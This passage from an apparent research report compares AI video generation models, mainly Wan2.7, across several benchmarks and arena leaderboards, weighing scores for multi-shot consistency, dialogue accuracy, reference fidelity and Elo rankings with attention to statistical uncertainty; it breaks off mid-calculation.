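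Wan2.7-Video had the highest sound attribution score of all 16 systems. This score measures how well the times when a voice is audible overlap with the times when the matching person's mouth is moving. A high score means the right person seems to be talking, but they may be saying the wrong words.

Wan2.7's weakest result was 0.617 for camera instructions, which cover the distance, angle, movement and framing of each shot. This was well below HappyHorse in fourth place. The result also needs some caution because two long-video systems with overall scores below 60, LongLive and Helios, got 0.956 and 0.944 for camera instructions, although both were very poor at placing people and objects where the script specified. Wei and colleagues compared three of their measures individually with human judgments, but the camera measure wasn't one of them.

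Longer scripts cost Wan2.7 little:

| System | Up to 4 shots | 5–10 shots | 11–15 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Wan2.7 | 73.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Kling 3.0 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Wan2.2 with storyboards and added sound | 71.8 | 62.8 | 60.1 |

The small recovery from 71.7 to 72.1 is probably noise, since at most about 80 prompts ask for more than ten shots. The flat scores also don't prove that characters stayed the same through 15 shots, because the overall score includes things like audio quality that have little to do with the number of shots, and the researchers don't break down the consistency measures by length. Wan2.7 scored 73.4 on realistic prompts and 70.5 on unrealistic ones, a drop similar to its competitors'.

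### A storyboard pipeline that matched Wan2.7

The same test provides the best available evidence on generating still images of the shots before the video. LTX-2.3 is an open model from Lightricks that generates one shot at a time, with sound. In one setup, Wei and colleagues had it generate every shot from text and then joined the results. In the other, Alibaba's Wan2.7-Image first turned the script into a set of stills, and LTX-2.3 used one still per shot as a visual guide.

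The storyboards raised its overall score by more than eight points, to slightly above Wan2.7's:

| Measure | LTX-2.3 from text | LTX-2.3 with storyboards | Wan2.7 from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (0–100) | 64.40 | 72.63 | 72.26 |
| Layout within a shot | 0.348 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| Layout across shots | 0.439 | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| Appearance across shots | 0.596 | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Voice across shots | 0.562 | 0.522 | 0.641 |
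| Sound attribution | 0.608 | 0.502 | 0.661 |
| Camera instructions | 0.781 | 0.814 | 0.617 |
| Gap between sound and picture (seconds) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Layout and appearance improved a lot because a still fixes where people stand and what they wear. A still contains no voice, and the voice and attribution scores fell slightly.

**The pipeline matched Wan2.7 overall but was less consistent.** Wan2.7 did better on appearance, layout and voices across shots, though the difference in layout is tiny. LTX-2.3 made up the difference by doing better on camera instructions and sound timing, which together are worth roughly 3.4 points. It also had cleaner audio.

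This is still an impressive result for a system that generates every shot separately. It suggests that using matching stills can provide much of the benefit of handling several shots in one request. However, the results also depend heavily on the model that animates the stills. With storyboards from Wan2.7-Image, four open video models got overall scores between 63.42 and 72.63. Wan2.2, which needed a separate program to add sound, scored lowest.

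Wei and colleagues didn't feed the storyboards to Wan2.7's own image-to-video model. Doing so might combine steadier framing with Wan2.7's better sound attribution, but it could also lose whatever the text-to-video model gains by planning the shots together. They also didn't compare costs. For a 15-shot script, the pipeline needs 15 stills and 15 separate generations, while Wan2.7 needs one request.

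### Prompts organized by sound

*CAST-Bench*, from November 2026, focuses more on sound. It has 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound, including speech, animals, instruments and background music. Each multi-shot prompt comes with a list of the people and sounds that belong in each shot, so the scoring can check whether a dog barks in the right shot, not just somewhere in the video.

Of these prompts, 439 are for a single shot and 461 are for two to nine shots. The researchers generated three videos per prompt with each model, most of them 10 seconds long at 720p. They tested twelve models on the single-shot prompts and nine of them on the multi-shot prompts as well.

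The researchers list affiliations with Northwestern Polytechnical, Zhejiang and Fudan universities. Two of their names, Weijie Kong and Qi Tian, also appear on the paper that introduced HunyuanVideo, a competing model from Tencent that the benchmark doesn't score. Alibaba's Qwen models act as judges, as they do in MSAVBench, but Wan2.7 doesn't seem to have benefited:

| Measure on multi-shot prompts | Wan2.7 | Wan2.7's place of nine | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
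|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (0–100) | 59.8 | 6th | 72.1 | 57.9 |
| Subject consistency (0–1) | 0.922 | 1st | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| Face consistency (0–100) | 43.3 | 3rd | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Requested number of shots (0–1) | 0.894 | 4th | 0.885 | 0.680 |
| Requested sounds present (0–1) | 0.537 | 5th | 0.613 | 0.394 |
| Speaker identity (2–10) | 4.98 | 8th | 5.94 | 5.12 |
| Audio production quality (1–10) | 6.60 | 9th | 7.64 | 6.82 |
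| Line correctness (0–1) | 0.343 | 9th | 0.589 | 0.471 |

First place for subject consistency is only weak support for Alibaba. The nine models scored between 0.882 and 0.922, so the lead is slim. More importantly, the program isolates the subject anew in each shot, then compares every frame with the first frame and the previous frame. The description of this procedure mentions no comparison between shots. A video in which a woman's face changes at every cut could therefore score well if each face stays the same within its shot.

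Face consistency is better evidence because it groups the faces in a video into identities and checks whether the number of identities is right and whether they stay stable. Wan2.7 came third with 43.3, far behind Seedance 2.5 (62.5) and Seedance 2.0 (59.5). Wan2.7 also produced the right number of shots much more often than Kling 3.0, which fits the explanation for their tie in MSAVBench.

### How much of the ranking is speech

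*CAST-Bench* gives five measures a weight of 10% each in its overall score: face consistency, audio production quality, presence of the requested sounds, speaker identity and line correctness. On multi-shot prompts, another 13 measures share the remaining 50%, or about 3.8% each.

Four of the five heavily weighted measures concern sound, and Wan2.7 came last on two of those four and eighth on another. If all 18 measures had equal weight, it would move from sixth to fifth, with 64.8 against 64.3 for Kling 3.0-Omni. The two models are nearly tied under either weighting.

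Leaving out speech changes much more. Five measures depend on it: line correctness, speaker identity, vocal and facial emotion, and two measures of lip movement. Without them, and with the other 13 weighted equally, Wan2.7 scores 75.3 and Kling 3.0-Omni scores 69.6. Wan2.7 is again fifth, but now clearly ahead of the four models below it. Its official sixth place is probably too low for a story without dialogue, but it fairly reflects the model's weakness in stories with conversations.

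Wan2.7's average score fell from 70.4 on single-shot prompts to 59.8 on multi-shot prompts, and this drop was also mostly due to speech. Lower scores for line correctness, speaker identity and lip timing account for about 8.7 of the 10.6 points, and the net effect of gains and losses in other scores accounts for the rest. Face consistency rose from 33.8 to 43.3.

Some of this fall comes from the scoring method. The average delay between voice and lips grew from 3.6 frames to 8.4 frames (about a third of a second), and the formula deducts ten points on this measure for each frame of delay. The multi-shot average also includes a measure for the number of shots, which the single-shot average doesn't include. A fall of 10.6 points therefore doesn't mean the videos were 10.6% worse.

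Wan2.7's score fell 13.6 points, from 70.43 with one shot to 56.79 with nine. Over the same range, Seedance 2.0 lost 8.1 points and Kling 3.0 lost 15.4. The nine-shot figure is based on only eight prompts, so the broad pattern is more reliable. After the large drop at two shots, the scores rise and fall without a steady decline. This is consistent with the nearly flat scores in MSAVBench, which has no single-shot prompts and so couldn't show the first drop.

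### Opposite results on dialogue

Wan2.7 had the lowest word error rate of the five closed systems in MSAVBench, but the worst line correctness of the nine systems in CAST-Bench. The results can be roughly compared because CAST-Bench's program calculates line correctness as 1 minus the word error rate, after capping that rate at 1. Capping can only lower the average error rate, so Wan2.7's average of 0.49 in MSAVBench implies an average line correctness of at least 0.51. Its CAST-Bench score was 0.343, which is at least 0.17 lower. The same calculation gives minimums of 0.46 for Seedance 2.0 and 0.32 for Kling 3.0, and both scored above their minimums in CAST-Bench, at 0.589 and 0.471. This reversal wouldn't happen if CAST-Bench were simply harder for every system by the same amount.

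Even the best result here, a word error rate of 0.49, means about one mistake for every two words in the script. The two tests rank Wan2.7 differently against its competitors, but its dialogue was unreliable in both.

The tests differ in several ways that could matter:

| | MSAVBench | CAST-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Clip length | 15 seconds by default | 10 seconds |
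| Average shots per multi-shot prompt | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Language | Speech in Chinese for 165 prompts, English for 64 and four other languages for 57 | English prompts, with spoken lines in nine languages |
| Speech recognition | FireRedASR2 or Whisper, depending on the language | Qwen3-ASR |
| What the program transcribes | Speech in individual shots | The whole soundtrack |

Prompts with too much dialogue for the time available are a likely cause of the low scores in CAST-Bench. One sample prompt gives an executive a 23-word speech in the first of three shots. At 2.5 words a second, the speech takes about nine seconds, nearly the entire clip, so no model could fit it into a third of the video at a normal pace. The researchers saw long lines cut off.

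MSAVBench scripts run 15 seconds by default and have more shots, so each shot is slightly shorter. Wei and colleagues don't report how many words the scripts contain. Crowded dialogue would explain low scores for every model, but not why Wan2.7 fell behind Kling 3.0, unless Wan2.7 handles crowding especially badly, which neither test measured.

Language may also play a part. Wei and colleagues used Chinese speech for 58% of their prompts, and Wan2.7 may be better at generating Chinese speech. CAST-Bench used English prompts for every model except the Kling models, which received Chinese versions because of their input limits, so a Chinese line could appear in an English prompt for Wan2.7 and a Chinese prompt for Kling. But Wan2.7 scored 0.749 for line correctness on the single-shot prompts, which were also in English, so language can't be the whole explanation.

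The scoring programs also handle extra material differently. If the MSAVBench program discards a segment that doesn't match the script, invented speech in that segment may not count as an error, whereas CAST-Bench counts all the speech in the soundtrack. MSAVBench could therefore favor a model that adds shots or generates too much speech, but neither paper reports how often Wan2.7 did so.

The May test can't have used Alibaba's June version of the model, but the November test may have. Neither paper names the version or reports whether Alibaba's automatic prompt rewriting was on. If rewriting changed a line of dialogue, the change would be counted as the video model's mistake.

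All of these explanations are inferences. The differences in length, language and scoring are documented, but nobody has published a test that changes one at a time. A small experiment could settle much of this by generating videos from 20 scripts, each at 10 and 15 seconds in both Chinese and English, and transcribing all the results with the same program. Until then, it is safer to plan for the lower score when writing English dialogue for several shots.

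Wan2.7 ranked first for sound attribution in MSAVBench but eighth for speaker identity in CAST-Bench. These results conflict less than they seem to because the benchmarks measure different things. Sound attribution depends on whose mouth moves while a voice is audible. Speaker identity also depends on the wording, so a missing line lowers the score even if everyone who talks is the right person. Wan2.7's dropped or garbled lines therefore lower two of its CAST-Bench scores, which together make up 20% of the overall score.

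Wan2.7 ranked low in both MSAVBench and CAST-Bench for synchronizing sound with video. It placed fourth of five in MSAVBench and last of nine in CAST-Bench for matching sounds to visible events, and fourth and eighth, respectively, for matching mouth movements to speech.

### Why single shots scored as less consistent

In *CAST-Bench*, Wan2.7 scored 0.922 for subject consistency on multi-shot prompts and 0.816 on single-shot prompts. It seems odd that a person would look more consistent in a video with cuts than in one without. The scoring doesn't generally favor multi-shot video, since the other eight models tested on both types of prompt averaged 0.906 on multi-shot and 0.911 on single-shot. On single-shot prompts, Wan2.7 had the lowest scores of all 12 models for both subjects and backgrounds.

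Unrequested cuts could explain this. For multi-shot videos only, the paper describes a step in which a program finds the cuts and starts a new comparison after each one. Without this step, if Wan2.7 added a cut to a single-shot video, the program would compare frames after the cut with the start of the video, such as a close-up with a wide view, and the score would fall.

Two observations suggest that this may have happened. In Ying and colleagues' test of chained clips, about a third of Wan 2.7's videos had unexpected cuts. The single-shot prompts printed in the CAST-Bench appendix also leave out Alibaba's phrase for preventing such cuts, "Generate single shot."

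The cuts would have to be common, though. Suppose one comes a third of the way through a clip, and the subject's similarity to the first frame then falls by 0.6. That comparison makes up half of each frame's score, so the clip loses about 0.2:

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{0.6}{2}=0.2$$

About half of the clips would need a cut like this to lower the average by 0.1. That is possible, but it is a larger share than Ying and colleagues found overall.

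Movement may account for some of the difference. A person who turns and walks for 10 seconds looks less like they did in the opening frame than one who moves for two seconds before the next cut restarts the comparison. Wan 2.7's clips had the most movement in the test by Ying and colleagues, so this would lower its score more than that of a model whose clips have less movement.

CAST-Bench doesn't report how many shots the single-shot videos contained, but a cut detector could count them. If it found few cuts, the low score would point to drift within a shot, a more basic problem than inconsistency between shots.

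### What the small gaps can support

For MSAVBench, Wei and colleagues had 30 experts make a total of 1,200 comparisons between pairs of anonymous videos. The resulting ranking of 16 systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the benchmark's automatic ranking. That is high, but the systems' scores range from 54 to 76, and it's easy to agree that a system at the top is better than one at the bottom.

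The agreement is less informative about close competitors. LTX-2.3 with storyboards, Wan2.7, Kling 3.0, HappyHorse and Sora 2 hold second to sixth place in the full list. If the experts had ranked those five in exactly the opposite order and agreed on everything else, the correlation would still be 0.94:

$$1-\frac{6\,(4^2+2^2+0^2+2^2+4^2)}{16\,(16^2-1)}\approx0.94$$

Each system also appeared in only about 150 of the experts' comparisons. At a 50% win rate, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so even the human ranking can't separate systems this close.

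The paper doesn't give the uncertainty in its automatic scores. If the scores of individual videos typically vary by ten points, which is an assumption, a difference of less than about 1.6 points between two systems could easily be chance with 286 prompts. The gap of 0.01 between Wan2.7 and Kling 3.0 is meaningless under any reasonable figure. The storyboard pipeline's lead of 0.37 isn't evidence that it's better, and Sora 2 is only about a point behind Wan2.7, which is too little to show which of the two is better.

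*CAST-Bench* compares its automatic scores with human ratings video by video, which is a harder test than comparing rankings of whole systems. Three people rated each of 50 videos per model. The correlation between human ratings and automatic scores was 0.833 for single-shot videos and 0.784 for multi-shot ones. Among individual measures, it was 0.872 for speaker identity and 0.602 for plausibility of movement. Wan2.7's low speaker-identity score is therefore among the better-supported results.

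The researchers also recalculated the scores of Seedance 2.0, Wan2.7 and Kling 3.0 using a quarter, half and three quarters of the prompts. Each model's score changed by less than three points, and their order stayed the same. Scores from the full set should vary less, but Wan2.7's deficit of 0.4 points to Kling 3.0-Omni is still too small to matter. Its lead of 1.9 points over the standard Kling 3.0 is more plausible, since Wan2.7 scored higher in every subset.

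A model's version also matters. HappyHorse was marginally behind Wan2.7 in MSAVBench and 6.6 points ahead in CAST-Bench, but the November test used a newer version, 1.1. Seedance 2.0 led Wan2.7 by 3.7 points in MSAVBench and 12.3 in CAST-Bench, and is the only model with a clear lead over Wan2.7 in both.

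## Benchmark results when references are supplied

The clearest scores for Wan2.7 with supplied references come from two benchmarks. In the larger benchmark, Wan2.7 followed the requested order of events as well as any competitor, but its people, objects and places resembled the references less closely than those of the five other commercial systems. The smaller benchmark compared three systems, including another from Alibaba, and Wan2.7 reproduced faces and voices best. Neither benchmark shows whether Wan2.7 can keep five characters consistent.

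### What MultiRef-Compass asked for

*MultiRef-Compass*, from July 2026, has 300 main samples, each with three reference inputs and a prompt of about 600 characters. Some samples show one person from several angles, to see whether the model produces one person or several. Others combine people with an object or a place. The hardest samples assign roles to several people or objects, such as who hands something over and who receives it.

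About 70% of the prompts include speech, and only 30% ask for several shots. The researchers don't publish separate scores for those multi-shot prompts. The results are therefore better evidence about matching references than about consistency across cuts.

Four of the 12 researchers, including the first author, list an affiliation with the Kling team, whose Kling 3.0 was one of the eight systems tested. Kling 3.0 scored highest for resemblance to the references, but Seedance 2.0 ranked first overall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos, including those from Google's Gemini-Omni.

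The systems didn't all receive the same inputs. If a model accepted only one reference image, the researchers stitched the views into a single picture for most samples with people. They don't name the models this affected. Wan2.7 accepts five references, so it probably received separate pictures. For samples with one person, it would have received three pictures of the same face, which a model can treat as three different people.

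### How closely people and places matched

The benchmark calls resemblance to the references entity fidelity. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. It takes 32 frames spread evenly through the video.
2. It finds each person and object in those frames and compares them with the references, using feature vectors. For a real person, the face counts for 60% and the body for 40%. For a place, the program compares whole frames and keeps only the best match.
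3. It averages the results and lowers the score if the resemblance fluctuates or fades.
4. It lowers the score again if a model judge finds that people or objects look pasted into the scene.

If $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity, $L$ the stability over time and $P$ the judge's rating of how natural the person looks in the scene, the score is

$$\text{EF}=\bar{s}\,(0.7+0.3L)\,P$$

$L$ and $P$ both run from 0 to 1. If the courier has an average similarity of 0.70, with $L=0.8$ and $P=0.9$, her score is about 0.59. A model that copied her photo into every frame might reach a similarity of 0.85 with perfect stability, but if $P$ were 0.6, its score would be 0.51. Drift can lower a score by at most 30%, and because only the best match for a place is kept, a shop can score well even if it changes later.

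These are the main results for the six commercial systems:

| System | Entity fidelity (0–1) | Correct roles (1–5) | Fine detail (1–5) | Order of events (1–5) | Spoken words (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 0.616 | 4.518 | 4.800 | 4.692 | 4.863 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.610 | 4.636 | 4.850 | 4.712 | 4.785 |
| Gemini-Omni | 0.597 | 4.629 | 4.437 | 4.748 | 4.723 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 0.595 | 4.574 | 4.850 | 4.703 | 4.854 |
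| Vidu Q3-Mix | 0.576 | 4.357 | 4.363 | 4.267 | 4.283 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.566 | 4.511 | 4.797 | 4.761 | 4.410 |

Wan 2.7 had the lowest entity fidelity of the six, at 0.5656. In the published table, it is also slightly below SkyReels-V3, an open model that scored 0.572. That comparison is uncertain because a caption elsewhere in the paper ranks SkyReels-V3 last of all eight systems after the discount for pasted-looking references. The caption accompanies one example, and it isn't clear whether its ranks apply to that example or to the whole benchmark.

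Safety filters blocked some of the 300 samples for two competitors, leaving 282 for Seedance 2.0 and 245 for Gemini-Omni. This can't explain Wan 2.7's gap to Seedance, because Seedance's 18 missing videos would need an average score below zero to bring its overall average down to Wan 2.7's level. For the same to happen to Gemini-Omni, its 55 missing videos would need to average about 0.43. That is possible but low, since the average across all systems was 0.575 even on the hardest group of samples.

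The researchers also repeated the judging five times on 60 samples, and the standard deviation of average entity fidelity was 0.005. Wan 2.7 trails Vidu by 0.011 and Kling by 0.050, so the evidence that it scores below Kling is much stronger than the evidence that it ranks last. Each repeat judged the same videos, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much the scores would change with new prompts or newly generated videos.

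The difference may also be hard to see. The judge scores fine detail by checking things like hairstyles, clothing, logos and room layout. Wan 2.7 scored 4.797 on detail, practically the same as Kling. Gemini-Omni scored higher on entity fidelity but much lower on detail. A user who cares about the pattern on a jacket would rank the models differently from one who cares about overall resemblance.

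### How much the five-point scores can show

The score for correct roles measures whether the model gives each person the right clothes, props and actions. The judge answers a list of questions with yes (5 points), partly (3) or no (1). Leaving out a required clothing item, prop or action counts as "partly". For example, if the prompt gives a courier an umbrella, the video loses fewer points when the courier never picks it up than when the shopkeeper ends up with it.

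Wan 2.7's score of 4.511 would result from about 12 "no" answers in 100, with the rest "yes". Seedance's 4.636 corresponds to about 9. Wan 2.7 ranked fifth of the six, but it was only 0.007 behind Kling, and the average varied by 0.035 when the researchers repeated the judging, so the order of those two is meaningless.

Wan 2.7's best result, the highest score for the order of events, calls for the same caution. This measure covers whether actions and shots come in the requested sequence without repeats. Wan 2.7 led Kling by 0.069 but Gemini-Omni by only 0.013, which is less than the 0.030 by which scores varied under repeated judging. Five systems, including Wan 2.7, did well, and only Vidu was far behind.

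Still, this fits Ying and colleagues' test of chained clips, where Wan 2.7 also came first for making requested events happen. Following a plot seems to be one of its more dependable abilities, at least when the prompt spells out the plot.

Four people compared pairs of videos to validate the benchmark. Systems' win rates in those comparisons correlated with their win rates on the automatic scores, at 0.938 for reference consistency and 0.964 for instruction following. As with MSAVBench, such agreement is weak evidence of how close competitors rank.

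### Dialogue again

One possible explanation for the conflict over dialogue between MSAVBench and *CAST-Bench* was that Wan2.7 handles Chinese speech better than English. In *MultiRef-Compass*, though, language made almost no difference to Wan 2.7, which got 82.6% of English speech items right and 84.0% of Chinese ones. Kling scored 90.6% in English and 97.6% in Chinese. These results weaken the language explanation but don't rule it out for the text-to-video model, because the test used reference-to-video generation and mostly single-shot prompts.

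Wan 2.7's mistakes were mainly missing speech and irrelevant remarks. It did much better at having the right person talk, scoring 4.870 out of 5, where models' scores ranged from 4.831 to 4.944. This supports the idea that its low score for speaker identity in *CAST-Bench* came partly from missing speech.

Wan 2.7 scored lowest of the six models at matching lips to speech, with 2.773 out of 5. The scoring program works only on steady faces that look toward the camera, so it discarded most videos. It kept 84 from Gemini-Omni but 47 each from Kling and Seedance, and the paper gives no count for Wan 2.7. Models that produce more head movement may score worse even when the result looks natural.

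### Faces and voices in MSAVBench

Wei and colleagues included a smaller test with references in their May benchmark. The test covers 96 of their scripts and uses 68 pictures of characters, 65 voice recordings and 32 pictures of places. The results table lists the model only as "Wan-R2V", but the paper's citation for it points to Wan2.7.

| Similarity to the reference | Wan2.7 | HappyHorse | DreamID-Omni |
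|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.368 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| Voice | 0.657 | 0.545 | 0.535 |
| General appearance | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.119 |

These results come from the same networks used to compare shots. Wan2.7 led clearly on faces and voices but trailed HappyHorse on general appearance.

The field was small, since the only other systems were Alibaba's own HappyHorse and DreamID-Omni, an open research model. **This test shows Wan2.7 ahead of another Alibaba model on faces, but not ahead of Kling or Seedance.**

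The two benchmarks conflict less than their rankings suggest. HappyHorse beat Wan2.7 on general appearance in both. Entity fidelity combines faces with bodies, objects and places, so a model that reproduces faces well can still rank last on it. But this explanation for the different rankings is a guess, because *MultiRef-Compass* doesn't publish a separate face score for Wan2.7 and it tested a newer version of HappyHorse.

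The similarity scores can't be read as percentages, and Wei and colleagues don't report what two real photos of one person, or two recordings of one speaker, would score. Scores also depend heavily on the network used. *MultiRef-Compass* uses a different voice network, and its pairs of recordings with the same timbre but different words typically scored only 0.30 to 0.45. Wan2.7's voice score of 0.657 is encouraging beside 0.545 and 0.535, but without a score for unrelated voices, it's unclear how close it is to a convincing copy. The face scores have another problem, because some of the reference characters are anime drawings and ArcFace, the face-recognition network, is designed for real faces.

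A match with the reference is also different from a match between shots. If the feature vectors of two shots each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the reference, their similarity to each other can be as low as

$$2c^2-1$$

At $c=0.9$, the two shots must score at least 0.62 with each other. At $c=0.368$, the lower limit is about $-0.73$, so the reference score guarantees almost nothing about consistency between the shots. They may still be very similar, but confirming that requires comparing them directly.

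The two benchmarks may also have tested different versions of the reference model. Alibaba Cloud lists a version dated 12 June 2026 and advertises its "superior stability for characters, props, and scenes". The MSAVBench results came out before that date, but MultiRef-Compass may have used the newer version. No published test compares the June version with the original, so there is no independent evidence that the update improved consistency.

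### Two newer tests without Wan2.7

Alibaba also promises that a storyboard image can control the direction of a story. *OmniVBench*, from September 2026, tests this kind of control, but Wan2.7 isn't among the 11 systems it evaluates. The benchmark has 813 cases. In its narrative group, a model has to turn a storyboard grid into a video, follow the plot of an existing video with different characters or settings, or continue from a previous shot.

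Holding a character's appearance and following a story turned out to be fairly separate abilities. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| System | People, objects and places | Narrative references |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.9 | 74.0 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 75.9 | 72.3 |
| Gemini Omni | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Vidu-Q2-Pro | 71.9 | 50.7 |
| Bernini (open) | 69.3 | 42.0 |

Across all 11 systems, scores spanned 18 points for people, objects and places, and 38 points for narrative references. Vidu mostly took the right information from narrative references (84.7) but often failed to carry out the rest of the instruction (56.6). Good results with portraits are therefore weak evidence that Wan2.7 will follow a nine-panel storyboard. The narrative score combines three kinds of task, and a third of it is visual quality, so even the tested systems have no separate storyboard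 score.

The other test covers characters who aren't present at the start. Many consistency measures compare later frames with the first one, so they would never check the shopkeeper, who appears only in the courier's last shot. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) instead tracks every person or object from the moment it appears. It tests systems including the much older Wan 2.1, but not Wan2.7, on 100 text prompts about animals, pedestrians, football and driving.

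Zhang and colleagues compared 5-second and 15-second clips from Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3. In the longer clips, the average difference between a subject's first and last appearance was 25.7% larger, while the difference between neighboring moments was only 3.0% larger. Subjects changed slowly, in steps too small to notice individually. The share of subjects that suddenly appeared, vanished or deformed also rose, from 13–14% to 16–19%. If Wan2.7 behaves similarly, a 10-second test would underestimate the drift in a 15-second clip.

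The paper's method is less useful for characters who leave and come back. It assigns a new track to each newly observed subject, and the paper describes no separate check that a returning person is the same one. If the courier left and a different woman returned in her jacket, the program might count two consistent women. Hard cuts are also a problem because everyone in the picture can disappear at once. A multi-shot version would have to separate the shots first and then match people between them.

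### Has anyone tested five characters?

Alibaba Cloud claims consistency for "up to five distinct characters", each with their own look and voice. The evidence for any number above two is thin:

| Test | Referenced subjects | Wan2.7 included? |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiRef-Compass* | Up to two different people in the combinations it lists | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | 68 character pictures across 96 scripts | Yes |
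| *MultiBinder* | Three people, or two people and three objects | No |
| *OmniVBench* | Several people, objects and places, with no scores by number | No |

*MultiRef-Compass* has only three reference inputs, so it can't test five characters. It reports results for four kinds of combination: one person from several views, two people with an object, two people with a place, and one person with an object and a place. The reference test by Wei and colleagues has fewer character pictures than scripts, so most scripts can't have involved several referenced people.

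More than 10% of the full set of 286 scripts in MSAVBench call for five or more subjects at once. Wan2.7's text-to-video model was tested on these scripts, but without references, and MSAVBench doesn't break down the scores by number of subjects. It mentions wrong subject counts as a common failure in crowded scenes but doesn't report how often Wan2.7 made that mistake.

The closest example to a five-character test, in *MultiBinder*, has two people, a table, a chair and a flower. *MultiBinder* reports that its own system kept all five distinct. In an example with three people, two of the older systems it compared, Phantom-1.3B and VACE-14B, produced the wrong number of characters. VACE-1.3B and Kling 1.6 produced three people but blended their features. These are individual examples, and all the systems are weaker or older than Wan2.7.

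There is some reason to expect five to be much harder than two. Across the systems in *MultiRef-Compass*, the average resemblance score for people fell from 0.693 when all the references showed one person to 0.541 in scenes with several roles, while scores for objects and places stayed around 0.65 to 0.68. Part of the fall may be a measurement problem, because crowded scenes contain smaller faces and more profiles.

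The number of character pairs that a model could confuse also grows quickly, from one pair with two characters to three with three and ten with five. If each character independently had a 90% chance of being rendered correctly, both would be correct in 81% of two-person clips, but all five would be correct in only 59% of five-person clips ($0.9^5$). The 90% is an assumption, and a model that confuses characters would probably do worse, since one swap makes two characters wrong.

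The only documented support for the claim is the five-reference limit in Alibaba Cloud's manual. That limit means the model will accept five portraits, but the manual gives no success rate for keeping them distinct.

A cheap, direct test would be to write 20 short stories and generate each with two, three, four and five referenced characters, giving every character a line and a distinct prop. At Beijing prices, the 80 clips of 15 seconds would cost 720 yuan at 720p. Generating a second scene for each story with the same references would double the cost, but would also show whether the characters stay the same between separately generated clips.

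## Arena rankings and hands-on tests

Wan2.7 ranks in the middle of the current field in blind votes. Voters preferred its image-to-video clips about as often as those of Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0, and clearly less often than those of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. But they mostly judged short clips made from one prompt or one image, so the rankings are weak evidence of whether a character stays the same after a cut.

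### Where Wan2.7 ranks

Two organizations run the best-known video leaderboards. Arena, formerly LMArena, grew out of research at UC Berkeley, and Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. On both sites, visitors see two videos without the models' names and choose the one they prefer. Both organizations sell services to businesses, but neither makes video models.

The table gives scores with 95% intervals and vote counts where the leaderboards publish them:

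| Leaderboard | Date | Wan2.7 | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Highest Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text-to-video | 1 December 2026 | Not in the top 15 | 1,480 | 1,428 | 1,505 (Kling 4.0) |
| Arena, image-to-video | 1 December 2026 | 1,429 | 1,479 | 1,443 | 1,498 (Kling 4.0) |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | About June 2026 | Not listed | 1,211 ±9 (8,194) | 1,211 ±10 (6,857) | 1,099 ±9 (6,027; Kling 3.0 Omni) |
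| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | August 2026 | 1,085 ±8 (5,164) | 1,192 ±7 (15,202) | 1,085 ±7 (8,383) | 1,071 ±6 (14,892; Kling 3.0) |

Arena added Wan2.7's text-to-video model on 29 May, eight weeks after its release, and the image-to-video model on 23 June, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Wan2.7's text-to-video model entered the Arena rankings in third place, according to an Arena post copied by traeai (2026), a site that summarizes posts about AI. The post doesn't include a score. On 12 May, Arena ranked HappyHorse's maker second with 1,435 ±9 and a Google model third with 1,372 ±11, so Wan2.7 probably started with a score between those two.

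By 1 December, Wan2.7 had dropped out of the top 15 on Arena. Google's Veo 3.1 held 15th place with 1,364, so Wan2.7 can't have a higher score if it is still listed. New competitors explain much of this fall, but Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 were there before Wan2.7 and have apparently overtaken it. Early scores are often imprecise. When Seedance 2.0 first appeared, Arena labeled its score preliminary, with an interval of ±15 from 2,702 votes.

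The image-to-video model's score has fallen much less. It entered in fifth place with 1,434, ahead of Grok Imagine Video and every version of Veo 3.1, according to a second Arena post copied by traeai. In December, Arena (2026) ranked it 14th out of 51, with a score of 1,429. At least six of the 13 models above it joined the board in August and September. The December board reports a total of 2.7 million votes but gives no interval or vote count for individual models.

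On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Wan2.7 tied with HappyHorse 1.0, SkyReels V4 and Veo 3.1 for seventh place. Its predecessor, Wan2.6, scored 893 and came 30th of 31. Alibaba's launch announcement did not compare the two models, and this gap is the clearest evidence that Wan2.7 improved on Wan2.6. But the leaderboard ranks models by how much people like the videos they make from a still image, and Wan2.7 may have improved at that without becoming more consistent across cuts.

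Artificial Analysis ranks silent videos separately. In August, the top five models for silent image-to-video all scored at least 1,325, and Wan2.7 wasn't one of them. Sound can change the order considerably. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shows HappyHorse 1.0 and Seedance 2.0 tied, although HappyHorse led by 84 points without sound.

Wan2.7 wasn't yet on that text-to-video board around June. invideo (2026), a company that sells AI video tools, reports that Wan2.7 ranked fourth for text-to-video with sound in August, with a score of about 1,163. That is plausible but second-hand, and invideo's list also puts HappyHorse below Wan2.7, which would be a large change from June.

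PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* gives Wan2.7 a score of 1,762 and credits Artificial Analysis. That figure looks wrong, because even the leaders of the Artificial Analysis boards described here scored below 1,400.

### How votes become scores

The scores use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model's score has no meaning by itself. What matters is the gap between two models, because it predicts how often people would prefer one to the other:

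$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. On Arena's image-to-video board in December, Seedance 2.0 had 1,479 and Wan2.7 had 1,429. The 50-point lead gives

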